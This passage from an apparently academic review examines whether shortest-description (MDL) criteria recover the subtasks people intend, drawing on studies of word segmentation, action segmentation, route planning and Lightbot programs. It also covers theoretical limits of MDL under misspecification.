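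A benchmark score measures a criterion and an algorithm together. To separate them, a researcher can compare the description lengths of the reference segmentation and the one the algorithm found. If the reference is shorter, the search has failed, as byte-pair encoding did on the reach-and-withdraw demonstrations. If the reference is longer, the criterion ranks another segmentation above it, and searching harder won't help. The comparison can also miss a problem with the criterion. Brent's result was longer than the reference, which looked like a pure search failure until someone else's search found a description shorter than the reference.

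Goldwater and colleagues gave evidence that their own search wasn't at fault. It reached nearly the same results whether it started with no boundaries inside utterances, a boundary after every phoneme or random boundaries. When they adjusted it to seek the single most probable segmentation, it found more probable ones, but word F1 stayed at about 54. On the shuffled transcripts, where the assumption of independence is correct, Brent's system reached only 81.3, so its search missed many words even with a suitable criterion.

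They also argue that the problem affects every model that treats words as independent. Any such model gives every ordering of the same words the same probability, and this part of the calculation dominates the total. Across 500 segmentations, the log probabilities under Brent's model and their own correlated at 0.95, although the two models make different assumptions about word frequencies.

It remains unclear why the one-pass searches do so well, and Goldwater and colleagues write that they have no special insight into it. If people also process speech once, in order and with limited memory, the search could help explain how they learn words rather than being a flaw. Pearl, Goldwater and Steyvers (2010) later examined more psychologically plausible ways to carry out the same Bayesian learning. But a method that succeeds because its search stops in the right place does not support the idea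 that the shortest description is correct.

### Letting words predict their neighbours

Goldwater and colleagues' second model is a bigram model, in which the probability of a word depends on the word before it. It uses a hierarchical Dirichlet process, in which each word has its own distribution over the words that follow it, and all these distributions share one base distribution.

The phrase "what's that" shows why this helps. "What's" still takes 5.9 bits, but "that" now takes only 1.1 bits after it, because it follows "what's" 46% of the time. The phrase takes 7.0 bits, the same as the merged word did. Joining the two words no longer saves bits on each use, so nothing offsets the bits needed for the extra dictionary entry. The rule about what can follow "abc" had the same effect in the robot and cup example.

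With the bigram model, word F1 rose from 53.8 to 72.3, and the share of joined phrases fell from 29% to 12%. It did better than the independent model that had the true dictionary. Hu and Guo (2025) reimplemented both models in *Using Context to Improve Word Segmentation* and also found the bigram model more accurate.

The improvement still depended on a parameter that controls how readily the model accepts a pair of words it hasn't seen together before. When the parameter is low, the model cuts words into pieces that can recombine in familiar ways, and when it is high, the model places fewer boundaries. Goldwater and colleagues reported the settings with the highest word F1, which is calculated using the correct boundaries. Someone with only unlabelled demonstrations couldn't choose settings this way.

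Many of the remaining errors also reflect regularities of English. The bigram model often treated the endings "-s", "-ing" and "-ed" as separate words. Linguists would call these endings meaningful units, but they are smaller than words.

The same problem should affect skill discovery. LOVE's penalty also ignores which skill came before, so it favours merging skills that usually follow one another, such as opening a cupboard and fetching a cup.

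### Watching a stream of actions

Psychologists have adapted the same kind of test to action. In the original language experiments, people listened to a stream of made-up words, such as "dutaba" and "patubi", with no pauses between them. Within a word, each syllable predicts the next, but several different syllables can follow the end of a word. Infants and adults can use this difference to tell the words from strings that cross a word boundary.

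Baldwin, Andersson and colleagues (2008), in *Segmenting dynamic human action via statistical structure*, replaced the syllables with video clips of small motions. They combined the motions into arbitrary "actions" and ran these together, so that only the sequence showed which motions belonged together. After watching, adults could distinguish the actions from motions that had never occurred together and from sequences that crossed a boundary between actions. Roseberry, Richie and colleagues (2011), in *Babies Catch a Break*, reported that seven- to nine-month-old infants also track such probabilities in continuous events.

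These experiments tested whether people recognised sequences, but not where they would place boundaries. Buchsbaum, Griffiths and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring action structure and causal relationships in continuous sequences of human action*, tested both. They used twelve clips of a person handling a bottle, such as blowing into it, wiping its top or sliding it across the table. They grouped these motions into four actions of three motions each and arranged the actions into a 23-minute video, where each occurred 90 times. The motions within an action always came in the same order, while any of the other three actions could follow when it ended.

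Buchsbaum and colleagues first gave these sequences, with one letter for each motion, to Goldwater and colleagues' independent-word model. Across a wide range of settings, the model never put a boundary in the wrong place. It found every boundary when the settings favoured short actions and a small repertoire. With other settings it missed some boundaries, joining neighbouring actions as it had joined neighbouring words.

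This success depends partly on how the video was made. The order of the actions was random except that no action followed itself, so the assumption of independence was nearly correct. With enough data, even that exception matters. Under the simple code of the key-door-gem game, two actions take 4 bits if coded separately and 3.58 bits if coded as one of the twelve possible pairs. The dictionary of pairs is 215 bits longer, so coding the actions separately gives the shorter description for the 360 actions in the video. Coding them in pairs would give the shorter description after about 1,040 actions, or a little over an hour.

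In the first experiment with people, 43 students watched the video with no instruction except to pay attention. They then watched ten minutes of the same actions in a new order and pressed a key whenever they thought one natural and meaningful unit had ended and another had begun. Some students saw a second set of actions, made of motions that never occurred together in the first set, so the results couldn't depend on one set looking more sensible. Buchsbaum and colleagues report that people could segment the video from the sequence alone, and that their key presses agreed with the recognition tests used in earlier work.

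### Adding causes and effects

Actions also differ from words in that they change things. Buchsbaum and colleagues extended the model so that some actions cause an effect, such as a door opening. In the extended model, an effect is likely just after a causal action and unlikely at any other point, including halfway through an action.

The description must then encode effects as well as motions. Suppose a causal action produces its effect 90% of the time, and the effect has a 1% chance of occurring at any other point. Encoding the effect then takes 0.15 bits if it follows a complete causal action and 6.6 bits if it falls in the middle of one. A boundary just before the effect can therefore shorten the description even if nothing in the motions alone suggests one. The choice of boundaries also affects which causes can be inferred, because only sequences that the model has identified as actions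 can be causes.

Three more experiments tested whether people combine the two kinds of evidence. In the second experiment, people perceived the statistically defined actions as coherent, meaningful and likely to cause effects. In the third, they picked out the sequence that caused an effect from a longer stream, and found it more coherent and meaningful than other sequences with equivalent statistics. The fourth put the two cues in conflict, and both influenced where people divided the stream and what they took to be the cause. Buchsbaum and colleagues conclude that people learn the divisions and the causes together, and that simpler rules don't explain the results.

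For demonstrations, this suggests that a code should describe changes in the world as well as movements.

### From words to subtasks

The observers in these experiments found units that no actor had intended. Researchers had grouped the motions arbitrarily, so a sequence such as blowing into a bottle, looking inside it and reading its label served no purpose, yet viewers came to see such sequences as meaningful. Buchsbaum and colleagues point out that in everyday life the units observers find are usually also ones the actor intended, because people reach and then grasp in order to pick something up. When a compression method agrees with people who watched a recording, the agreement may show only that both detected the same repetition, and not how people plan their own tasks.

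The word experiments also had advantages that demonstrations rarely offer. Each word in the transcripts occurs 25 times on average, always with exactly the same phonemes. The action experiments similarly reused the same twelve clips, whereas a robot's reaches are never exactly alike.

The largest difference is that words have an agreed dictionary. Speech has structure at several levels, including endings, words and phrases, and "what's that" is a real unit at the phrase level. The independent model's choice of it counted as an error only because English spelling puts a space in the middle. Brent called this spelling an imperfect standard, and Goldwater and colleagues note that young children seem to learn some phrases, such as "bye bye" and "that's right", as single units.

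Subtasks nest in the same way, but no spelling convention determines which level to use as the reference. People can consistently divide a video into small units, such as reaching, grasping and turning, or into larger ones, such as opening a door. Suppose a recording shows someone opening ten doors in a row, and a method separates every reach, grasp and turn. The method gets a perfect score against the finer reference. Against the coarser one, none of its segments are correct, and only 9 of its 29 boundaries are.

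The evidence that matters may also differ between small and large units of activity. *Using movement and intentions to understand human activity* (2009) found that changes in movement were more strongly associated with the boundaries of small units than with those of large ones. A code for movements alone may therefore agree better with people's division of activity into small units than into large ones.

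One response is to keep every level of the hierarchy, as in a method Carl de Marcken published in 1996. As Brent describes it, the method looks for the shortest nested description of a text and treats every unit as a possible word, without deciding which are words. This indecision was a drawback for finding words, but it suits subtasks better, since a demonstrator can be turning a handle and leaving the house at the same time. Keeping every level also makes success easier to claim, because a hierarchy with enough levels will contain almost any boundary a researcher looks for.

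## Do people divide their own tasks so as to minimise description length?

The case for using compression to infer intentions would be stronger if people organised their own plans, and not only the actions they watch others perform, into compact hierarchies, because description length would then model part of the process that produced the recording. If people divide tasks for some other reason, the shortest description will match their subtasks only by coincidence. Psychologists have studied how people divide tasks when finding routes, solving puzzles and writing short programs.

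### Compressing every route through a town

In *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014) asked which hierarchy would best serve an agent that must solve many tasks in one environment. They represented the environment as a graph whose points are states, with a line between two states if one action leads from one to the other. Each task is to take the shortest route from one point to another, and every pair of points is included. A candidate hierarchy divides the graph into regions and gives the agent a subtask for each way out of a region, such as going to a particular door.

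The score of a hierarchy is its marginal likelihood. An agent with a given set of subtasks could follow many different policies, and the score is the proportion of them that produce all the required routes. Taking logarithms turns it into a code length:

code length = Σᵢ [ tᵢ · log₂(dᵢ + oᵢ) + uᵢ · log₂ dᵢ ]

The sum runs over every step of every route. At step i, the agent has dᵢ neighbouring states to choose from and oᵢ subtasks it could start. The indicator tᵢ is 1 if the step requires a choice in the plan for the whole task. The indicator uᵢ is 1 if the step settles, for the first time, what a subtask does in that state. It is 0 when the subtask is used there again, so reuse offsets the description length that the subtask adds.

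One of Solway and colleagues' graphs represents a town with ten locations, each with three neighbours. A single street joins the town's two halves, which have five locations each. The 90 possible journeys take 222 steps in all. Without subtasks, each step is a choice among three neighbours, so describing the journeys takes 352 bits. Now suppose each half has one subtask, going to the other half, and for simplicity that the agent can start it from any location. Each choice then has four possibilities and takes 2 bits. But only 162 choices remain, because an agent that has to cross the town makes one choice to reach the other side. Describing these choices takes 324 bits, and specifying the two subtasks takes another 16, for a total of 340.

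The reduction in description length is small because the subtasks make short journeys slightly longer to describe. The same trade-off affects how quickly an agent finds a solution. Suppose it guesses complete routes at random until it finds the right one. The longest journeys take five steps, so without subtasks it needs 3⁵ = 243 attempts on average. Once it has learned to cross the town, these journeys require only three choices among four options, and the average falls to 4³ = 64 attempts. For a journey of one step, the average rises from three attempts to four.

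In each case, the code length is the base-2 logarithm of the expected number of attempts. The hierarchy with the shortest code therefore also minimises the geometric mean of the number of attempts per task or subtask. This is Solway and colleagues' main theoretical result, and it gives people a practical reason to prefer compact hierarchies. But the equivalence depends on how the agent searches, so a person who explores routes systematically may benefit from different subtasks.

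An agent can learn more slowly with a bad hierarchy than with none. In a simulation of four connected rooms, an agent with subtasks for reaching doorways learned faster than one without subtasks, but an agent with subtasks for reaching corners learned much more slowly than either.

Here the compressed data are solutions to all the tasks an agent might face, whereas earlier sections compressed recordings of what it did. In the three-disk Tower of Hanoi, the best hierarchy has three regions, one for each position of the largest disk, so its boundaries are the moves of that disk. The textbook plan also divides the puzzle at these moves, but neither Sequitur nor the shorter hand-made grammar produced that division when compressing a single solution to the five-disk puzzle. Someone who has only recordings may therefore find different subtasks from a person who learned the puzzle by solving many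 versions of it, even if both look for the shortest description.

### Bus stops and bottlenecks

Solway and colleagues tested their theory in four experiments. In the first, 40 people learned the ten-location town without ever seeing a map. In each round of training, they saw icons for all ten locations in a random arrangement and had to pick out the three neighbours of the highlighted one. After 40 or 55 minutes of training, they chose a site for a bus stop that they could jump to from anywhere while making deliveries. After an adjustment for chance, the two locations at the ends of the connecting street were their first choice 4.4 times as often as the others. Every location had the same number of neighbours and appeared equally often on average, so people must have worked out something about the layout as a whole.

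But a person could choose these sites without planning hierarchically. The two sites are 1.9 steps on average from the rest of the town, compared with 2.3 or 2.9 for the others, so a bus stop there saves the most walking. Solway and colleagues recognised that the question might have prompted a special way of thinking, and left it out of the next two experiments.

Those experiments used a town with 19 locations, one of which connected two regions. Participants saw the map from time to time, so the connecting location was easy to find, and the experiments tested whether they used it in planning. Ten people marked the locations on a shortest route in any order, or named just one of them, and they tended to pick the connecting location first. Another 21 people judged whether a given location lay on the shortest route between two others. They were correct 98% of the time, and answered faster when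 the question was about the connecting location, whether the right answer was yes or no. Both results suggest that people thought of the connecting location before the rest of the route.

In the last experiment, 35 people solved three-disk Tower of Hanoi problems. Some problems had two equally short solutions, one moving the largest disk once and the other moving it twice. Seventeen people chose the solution with one move of the largest disk more often, and seven chose the other more often. The theory predicts a difference in this direction if people plan across regions first and prefer to keep few subgoals in mind.

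Solway and colleagues suggest that people might approximate the best hierarchy by learning to predict what comes next, which can also reveal tightly connected regions, rather than by calculating the score. Their experiments support the division that minimises description length, but the same division follows from many other theories, because each environment in the experiments has an obvious bottleneck.

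### Dividing a task to make planning cheaper

*Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2023) proposes that people choose subgoals to reduce the work of planning. Its example is a person who rarely goes from the office to the post office but knows the way to a café between them. Planning a route to the café and then onwards may be easier than planning the whole journey at once.

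The model has three levels. At the lowest, a search algorithm finds a route from the current state s to a subgoal z. The middle level chooses a sequence of subgoals that leads to the final goal g. Its value, for algorithms that always find a shortest route, is

V(s, g) = max over z [ −steps(s, z) − search(s, z) + V(z, g) ]

where steps is the length of the route, search is the time the algorithm takes to find it, and V(g, g) is zero. The agent may also choose g itself as the next subgoal, which amounts to planning the rest of the journey in one go. The top level selects the set of subgoals with the highest average value over all the tasks the agent might face.

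Subgoals help because search effort can grow much faster than route length. If every location leads to three new ones, a six-step search has 3⁶ = 729 candidate routes, while two three-step searches have only 27 each. *Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2020) reports that one well-placed subgoal in an open grid reduced the number of states an algorithm had to visit from 49 to 26.

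The best subgoals depend on the search algorithm. Breadth-first search examines all states one step away, then all states two steps away, and so on. It never has to examine a state twice, but it has to store every state it has reached. Iterative deepening follows one route at a time up to a limited depth, then starts again with a higher limit. It repeats a lot of work but stores only the current route. It resembles a strategy that Adriaan de Groot observed in chess players. Both algorithms benefit from a subgoal in the middle of a grid, but a random walk doesn't, because it would often have reached the goal without passing through the subgoal.

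Solway and colleagues' theory can itself be read as a theory of planning effort for an agent that guesses complete routes at random, so the two theories disagree partly about how people search. They also differ on when a subtask is worth having. Subtasks shorten a description when they recur, whereas dividing a task can make planning easier even if a person will do the task only once. In the key-door-gem game, the shortest description of a single performance contained no subtasks, but a player who found it easier to plan the walk to the key before thinking about the door would still have used them.

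The 2020 paper also applied the planning model to Solway and colleagues' experiments. With breadth-first search, the model accounted for the findings from the 19-location town. It didn't explain people's choice of bus stops in the ten-location town, because no subgoal there reduced the total amount of travelling and planning. Correa and colleagues suggested that people may choose bus stops and subgoals by different processes.

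### Graphs that separate the theories

The theories compared in the 2023 paper largely agree about which locations in the ten-location town are the best subgoals, because the town is symmetrical and has one conspicuous crossing. Data from it therefore can't be used to tell which theory is right, so Correa and colleagues calculated the predictions of several theories for all 11,117 connected graphs with eight points.

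In 2020, Tomov and colleagues proposed a third account of why people form hierarchies. In their model, people infer regions in the environment, assuming that connections are dense within regions and sparse between them. The prior on the number of regions is a Chinese restaurant process. People also expect states within a region to have similar rewards, and tasks to start and finish in the same region. The most probable set of regions under this model gives the shortest description of the map in a code matched to the model's probabilities, whereas Solway and colleagues' hierarchy gives the shortest description of the routes.

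The comparison also included simple measures from graph theory, such as betweenness centrality, which measures how often a location lies on the shortest routes between other locations. Across the 11,117 graphs, its predictions closely matched those of the planning model with iterative deepening. The predictions of the planning model with a random walk agreed with those of a simpler measure, the number of neighbours a location has. Solway and colleagues' theory, Tomov and colleagues' theory and planning with breadth-first search each made distinctive predictions.

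Correa and colleagues then ran an experiment on 30 graphs, drawn at random from the 1,676 that had enough long routes. Of the 952 people who completed it, 806 navigated efficiently enough to be included. Each person learned one graph by making 60 journeys. The locations appeared in a random order around a circle, so distances on the screen gave no clue to the route. During a journey, people could see only the connections from their current location, but they saw all the connections after every fourth journey.

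Half of the journeys were a single step long. Correa and colleagues added these to even out how often participants visited each location. Without them, the locations that the planning model favoured would also have been the ones participants visited most, and participants might have named a location simply because they remembered it.

After the journeys, participants answered three kinds of question. For each of ten routes, they chose a location they would visit along the way. For the same routes, they chose a location they would set as a subgoal, or picked the destination if they wouldn't use one. Finally, they chose one location for teleportation, much like Solway and colleagues' bus stop.

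The table shows how well each theory predicted the answers. The figures are likelihood-ratio statistics, which equal twice the gain in log-likelihood over random choice, so higher is better.

| Predictor | Subgoal | Location along the way | Teleportation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning cost, iterative deepening | 5,183 | 3,941 | 156 |
| Planning cost, breadth-first search | 4,413 | 3,403 | 55 |
| Planning cost, random walk | 687 | 1,822 | 40 |
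| Description length (Solway and colleagues) | 3,930 | 3,073 | 114 |
| Inferred regions (Tomov and colleagues) | 3,679 | 3,056 | 102 |
| Betweenness centrality | 5,598 | 4,666 | 307 |
| Number of neighbours | 2,534 | 1,923 | 116 |
| Visits during the journeys | 3,223 | 2,673 | 103 |

Planning cost with iterative deepening predicted people's choices better than description length did for all three questions. With breadth-first search, planning cost did better on two of them, and with a random walk it did worse on all three. The results therefore support planning cost only with a suitable search algorithm. Correa and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment provides little evidence about which algorithm people use, since most planning steps are invisible.

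The differences are clear but moderate. Encoding a random choice among the seven possible answers to the subgoal question takes 2.8 bits. Description length reduces this by about 0.35 bits per answer, planning cost with iterative deepening by 0.46, and betweenness by 0.50. All three leave much of what people chose unexplained.

The comparison also put description length at a disadvantage. The planning model gave each location its own value as a subgoal, whereas Solway and colleagues' theory divides a graph into regions. To turn these regions into subgoals, Correa and colleagues gave every location on a boundary a 1 and every other location a 0. Binary scores like these will usually predict choices less precisely than a ranking of all the options. Where they could, Correa and colleagues also excluded trivial divisions, such as a single region covering the whole graph. They say this was necessary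 for graphs of this size, which suggests that the shortest description sometimes contained no useful subtasks. The experiment couldn't test what Tomov and colleagues' theory predicts about rewards or the distribution of tasks, because neither varied.

Betweenness did best for every question, although it does not measure planning effort. Correa and colleagues suggest that people use something like it as a shortcut, because it picks out nearly the same subgoals as the planning model and takes less computation. A simpler possible explanation is that people had no subgoals and named any location on the route. They would then name locations with high betweenness most often, because those locations are on the most routes. The answers to the subgoal question were almost the same as the answers about a location along the way, with a correlation of 0.98 across locations.

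Some evidence connects the answers to behaviour. People who named a subgoal more often, instead of picking the destination, had taken shorter routes (a correlation of −0.29). When a journey had several equally short routes, 75.4% of the routes people took passed through the subgoal they later named for it, compared with 70.5% expected by chance. The theories also ranked similarly when Correa and colleagues used them to predict these routes. But the effect is small, and participants had seen on-screen advice that subgoals might be helpful.

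The answers about teleportation correlated less strongly with the other two, at 0.58, although each person gave only one such answer, which makes the measure noisier. The lower correlations weaken the most striking result from 2014, since the bus-stop question was of the same type.

### Plans written as programs

Players of Lightbot, a game designed to teach programming, write down their whole task hierarchy, whereas a questionnaire reveals one subgoal at a time. They program a robot to switch on all the blue tiles on a grid of blocks, using five actions (walk, jump, turn left, turn right and switch a light), and can store sequences of actions as subroutines. A program's length is the total number of instructions in the main program and its subroutines, so an instruction inside a subroutine counts once however often the subroutine runs.

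Sanborn, Bourgin and colleagues (2018), in *Representational efficiency outweighs action efficiency in human program induction*, used puzzles in which the route with the fewest actions is not the one with the shortest program. In one puzzle, the shortest route takes 46 actions and compresses to a program of 29 instructions. Another route takes 87 actions but is so repetitive that it needs only 22 instructions.

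The study divided 164 people with no programming experience into four groups. Two groups could use subroutines and two couldn't. In each pair, one group received instructions to keep its solutions short and bonuses for doing so, while the other received a fixed payment for each solved puzzle and no advice about length.

People without subroutines were good at finding short routes: 55% of solutions in the fixed-payment group and 61% in the bonus group used the fewest possible actions. People with subroutines wrote shorter programs, but their robots took more actions. This was true even in the group with no bonus for short programs and no length counter. Sanborn and colleagues conclude that people care more about the efficiency of the representation than about the number of actions.

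The game may have encouraged this preference, because participants had to drag each instruction into place, so a shorter program took less work even without a bonus. Participants without subroutines offer a better test, since a repetitive route only meant more dragging for them. On two of the three puzzles designed for this comparison, those with no incentive to be brief wrote more compressible sequences than those with one, and on the third there was no significant difference. Sanborn and colleagues suggest that a repetitive route is easier to remember while planning.

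If people choose repetitive routes for this reason, their demonstrations will contain more repetition than the task requires, which should help compression find the subtasks. But this advantage may not extend to tasks where people can't store a sequence under a single name, or where doing an extra action takes more effort than watching a robot do it.

### Reuse beyond program length

Correa, Sanborn and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the hierarchical structure of human plans via program generation*, used the same game to compare several explanations of the programs people write. They found that people prefer shorter programs and fewer actions, but that neither preference explains how much people reuse their subroutines.

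In one puzzle, the robot has to follow an S-shaped path. Many people stored the sequence "walk, walk, walk, switch" as a subroutine and used it three times, which reduced 18 actions to 13 instructions. Fewer people wrote a program whose subroutine ran only twice, although the more common program was no shorter and took no fewer actions.

Correa and colleagues explain this with a model in which people infer a grammar of actions while they plan. Each time a subroutine appears in a program, it becomes more likely to appear again, as in the Chinese restaurant process. The model comes from the same line of research as Goldwater and colleagues' work on words. It predicted people's programs better than program length or the number of actions did. Correa and colleagues also report that people preferred hierarchies that made the task simpler to solve, which fits the findings about planning effort.

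The preference for reuse is evidence against program length, but not against every description length. Program length counts every instruction equally, whether it calls a subroutine for the first time or the fifth. The grammar model assigns a probability to every program, so it also defines a code in which a familiar subroutine has a shorter codeword than a new one. With the restaurant process and α = 1, for example, three calls to a single subroutine take 1.6 bits. If the third call is to a new subroutine instead, the calls take 2.6 bits, not counting the bits needed to specify what the new subroutine does. People's programs may therefore be close to the shortest in some code, but researchers had to look at the programs to find out which one.

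The screen displayed the number of instructions while participants worked, which could have increased the influence of program length. This counter is less likely to explain the additional preference for reuse, since it didn't reward reuse.

*Human Priors in Hierarchical Program Induction* (Ho, Sanborn and colleagues, 2018) comes closest to the situation of an algorithm that receives a demonstration. The researchers showed 77 people an animation of the robot solving a puzzle and asked them to reconstruct the program behind it, with a bonus for coming close to the original. They analysed only programs that reproduced the actions in the animation, so the programs could differ only in their hierarchy. For comparison, they sampled other programs that reproduced the same actions, using only subroutines that had at least two instructions and ran at least twice.

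People's programs were longer than the sampled ones. They had fewer levels, fewer but longer subroutines, and a shorter main program. A model that used these and other features distinguished people's programs from the sampled ones in all five rounds of testing, while a model that used only length failed in all five. This is consistent with the earlier finding that people like short programs, because the sampled programs were already fairly compact. Among programs without obvious waste, shorter ones were no more likely to be what a person would write.

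In one of Ho and colleagues' examples, a person wrote the 33-instruction program that produced the robot's path, so we know the intended structure. An algorithm found a 26-instruction program with the same number of subroutines that produces exactly the same path. A method that minimised the number of instructions would therefore reject the person's program. That program includes a subroutine that runs only once, for walking to a second set of stairs and climbing it. Storing that sequence separately makes the program longer, but it keeps one stage of the task in one place.

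## When does the shortest description depart from the demonstrator's intention?

The Lightbot player who stored a single trip up the stairs as a subroutine kept a boundary that a shorter program would have removed. The shortest description can also remove the boundary around a subtask that occurs in every recording. In the key-door-gem game, we can calculate how many bits removing the boundary saves and identify what evidence would make the shortest description include it again.

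### Merging the key and the door

Suppose the player performs the game eight times, four times in the order K, D, G and four times in the order G, K, D. The player still thinks of fetching a key and opening a door as separate subtasks, but in these recordings the door always comes straight after the key. With K, D and G as skills, the description takes 74 bits, as before, including 36 for the dictionary. Replacing K and D with a single entry KD leaves the dictionary at 36 bits, because it contains the same twelve actions. Each performance now needs only two 1-bit labels, so the total falls to 36 + 16 = 52 bits.

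| Skills | Dictionary | Total, 8 performances | Total, 40 performances |
|---|---|---|---|
| K, D, G | 36 | 74 | 226 |
| KD, G | 36 | 52 | 116 |
| KDG, GKD | 72 | 80 | 112 |

More data of the same kind strengthens the case for the merger, because each further performance adds 4.75 bits to the description with three subtasks but only 2 bits to the description with KD. From the 37th performance on, storing the two whole performances takes even fewer bits, so the boundary next to G disappears as well.

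Suppose there is a ninth performance in which the door is already open, so the player fetches a key and goes straight to the gem. K has now occurred without D, so the dictionary needs an entry for K, but it can also keep KD. A dictionary of KD, K and G takes 48 bits, 12 more than one of K, D and G. Both have three entries, so each label takes log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, and KD saves one label each time it occurs. The saving exceeds 12 bits from the eighth occurrence on. With eight occurrences and the extra performance, the totals are 76.5 bits with KD and 77.2 without it. If entries could refer to one another, as Sequitur's rules do, the entry for KD wouldn't have to spell out K again, and KD would shorten the total after fewer occurrences.

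A robot that has learned KD as a string of eight actions will press the door buttons even when the door is open, which the player wouldn't do. The door is open in the ninth recording, but the dictionary only shows that K sometimes occurs alone. It has no rule for choosing between K and KD.

### Habits, corridors and rare steps

Habits shorten descriptions as effectively as subtasks do, because a code can measure how consistent a pattern is but not whether it serves a purpose. Suppose the player takes two unnecessary steps after picking up each key, to avoid a table that is no longer there. Including the detour in K adds 6 bits to the dictionary once. Leaving it out adds at least 6 bits of corrections every time, so the detour becomes part of the skill as soon as it has occurred twice. Recruiting more demonstrators won't help if they all learned the task, and the detour, from the same person.

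A repeated sequence of actions can also look more purposeful than it is. *Toward Strategy Identification and Subtask Decomposition In Task Exploration* (2025) turns sequences of two, three and four actions into subtasks. It found fewer subtasks at each greater length, and concluded that the longer ones were purposeful and not random combinations of shorter ones. But random actions can produce the same decline. In 1,000 actions drawn at random from a set of eight, all 64 possible pairs will probably occur at least five times. Only about 25 of the 512 possible triples will occur that often, and almost certainly none of the 4,096 possible sequences of four.

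The environment can move a boundary as well as remove one. Suppose a corridor of four forced steps, C, leads from the key to a room containing a door and a gem. After picking up the key, the player chooses the door or the gem and walks to it. The intended units are K, CD and CG, and their dictionary takes 60 bits because it stores the corridor twice. Moving the corridor into the key skill gives the units KC, D and G, which take 48 bits. Each performance has two labels either way, so the second dictionary stays 12 bits shorter for any number of performances. It puts the boundary at the end of the corridor, where the actions start to differ, although the player chose a goal at the beginning.

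Jiang and colleagues' grid experiments largely avoided this problem because each task had its own random arrangement of walls, objects and starting position, so no single corridor could recur often enough to become a skill. Recordings from one real kitchen share the same layout, so the problem can arise there.

A driving experiment produced boundaries that depend on the layout of the routes. Qiu, Zheng and Zhang (2024), in *Identifying Selections for Unsupervised Subtask Discovery*, criticise methods that only maximise likelihood for ignoring how subtasks give rise to the data. They treat a subgoal as a selection, meaning that the recorded actions are the ones that achieve it, as when someone who wants a picnic goes shopping and then drives to the park. They look for the smallest set of skills that places a state in two different skills whenever it calls for two different policies.

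In the experiment, cars followed one of two routes that crossed twice. Each car's task was to follow a single route to the end, but the algorithm cut every recording into three, at the crossings. These cuts make sense for imitation, since a crossing has more than one way out, but a driver who only follows one route has the same aim before and after each crossing.

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether subgoals behave like selections. Given the current position and steering, the subgoal gave no significant information about the next position (p = 0.40), as they had predicted. The same would be true of a goal that lasted for the whole route, so the test doesn't show that the boundaries belong at the crossings. Still, in a simulated kitchen, the method's skills helped an agent learn new combinations of subtasks better than three other methods did.

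The shortest description can also treat a rare but intended subtask as noise, because doing so adds few bits. Suppose that in one of 100 performances, each with three subtasks, the player also switches off an alarm, which takes four actions. Adding the alarm to the dictionary as a fourth skill takes 12 bits and raises every label from 1.58 bits to 2, so the description grows by about 139 bits. Writing the four actions out once as an exception adds only about 20 bits, 12 for the actions and 8 for their position. A code with shorter codewords for common labels reduces the difference to a bit or two, but still gives no reason to make the alarm a skill.

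Methods that tolerate errors can leave out the alarm, since this gets only 4 of 1,204 actions wrong. LOVE's penalty leaves some labels unused, so after training Jiang and colleagues keep only the skills whose share of use exceeds a threshold. This is a sensible way to remove empty labels, but it could also remove a subtask that the player performs only in an emergency.

### What consistency guarantees

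The best argument for trusting the shortest description is that MDL is consistent, meaning that with enough data it finds the true distribution if a candidate model contains it. Grünwald and Roos report that it also typically selects the smallest such model, with probability 1. But these results concern how probable each recording is, not how to divide a recording into subtasks.

A code that predicts each label from the previous one shows this gap. Such a code removed the reason to merge "what's that", and it also removes the saving from each use of KD. Suppose the model includes rules for which skills can come first and which can follow each skill. For K, D and G, the rules are that K or G comes first, D follows K, G follows D, and K follows G. Each performance then takes 1 bit, which specifies whether it starts with K or G. It also takes 1 bit if the skills are KD and G.

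The two models now give every recording the same probability and differ only in their own length. If the rules take one bit for each possible first skill and one for each ordered pair of skills, they take 12 bits for K, D and G and 6 for KD and G. The totals for n performances are

K, D, G: 36 + 12 + n = 48 + n

KD, G: 36 + 6 + n = 42 + n

The merged dictionary is 6 bits shorter, so the prior implied by this code favours it by 64 to 1. According to *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, no data can change the relative probability of two theories that make the same predictions.

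The consistency theorem doesn't recover the missing boundary either, because it guarantees the smallest model that contains the true distribution, which here is KD and G. A different way of encoding the rules could reverse the 6-bit lead, but the boundary would then come from the choice of code rather than from the demonstrations.

### When every candidate is wrong

The consistency guarantee assumes that one of the candidates is correct. Grünwald and Langford prove in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* that when none is correct, a common two-part version of MDL can fail to select the best candidate, no matter how much data it receives.

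Their proof uses rules that predict a yes-or-no answer. Suppose one good rule is wrong 20% of the time. Infinitely many bad rules each guess on the 70% of examples that are hard and are always right on the rest, so each is wrong 35% of the time. In 1,000 examples, about 700 are hard. A given bad rule has a chance of only 2^(−700) of guessing them all correctly, but among the first 2^700 bad rules, one probably does. Naming that rule takes about 700 bits, and it has no errors to list. The good rule takes few bits to name, but listing its 200 or so errors takes about 717. MDL therefore chooses the lucky rule, which will be wrong on 35% of new examples.

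With 10,000 examples, the lucky rule is a different one, but naming it takes about 7,000 bits and listing the good rule's errors takes about 7,200, so the choice never improves. Grünwald and Langford show that when the best rule is wrong 20% of the time, MDL can select a rule that is wrong up to about 36% of the time. This happens because the code assumes that a rule's errors are equally likely on every example, but the bad rules make all their errors on the hard examples.

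Recordings of people can be similarly uneven. Someone's walk along a corridor is easy to predict, but their fumbling with a lock is not. A model that assumes the same amount of noise throughout a skill misses this difference, and a large space of possible skills may contain one that happens to fit the fumbling. Grünwald and Langford's theorem doesn't cover skill discovery, so this is a reason for caution, not proof that the same failure occurs.

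Grünwald and Roos call the models in that proof quite artificial, but they report that Grünwald and van Ommen found the same failure in ordinary regression (*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, 2014). MDL eventually finds the best model in a finite list, but it can choose arbitrarily bad ones even when the sample is fairly large. De Heide later found the problem in some real data sets.

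Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power η, usually below 1, and to learn η from the data with a separate procedure. In a two-part code, this would mean minimising

L(H) + η · L(D | H)

which gives less weight to fitting the demonstrations. In the example with a ninth performance, setting η to 0.5 would delay the point at which KD pays from its eighth occurrence to its sixteenth. It wouldn't help with the original eight performances, where the totals would be 44 bits for KD and G and 55 for K, D and G. The remedy protects against fitting noise, and the link between K and D in those recordings isn't noise.

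### Separating what an agent wants from how it plans

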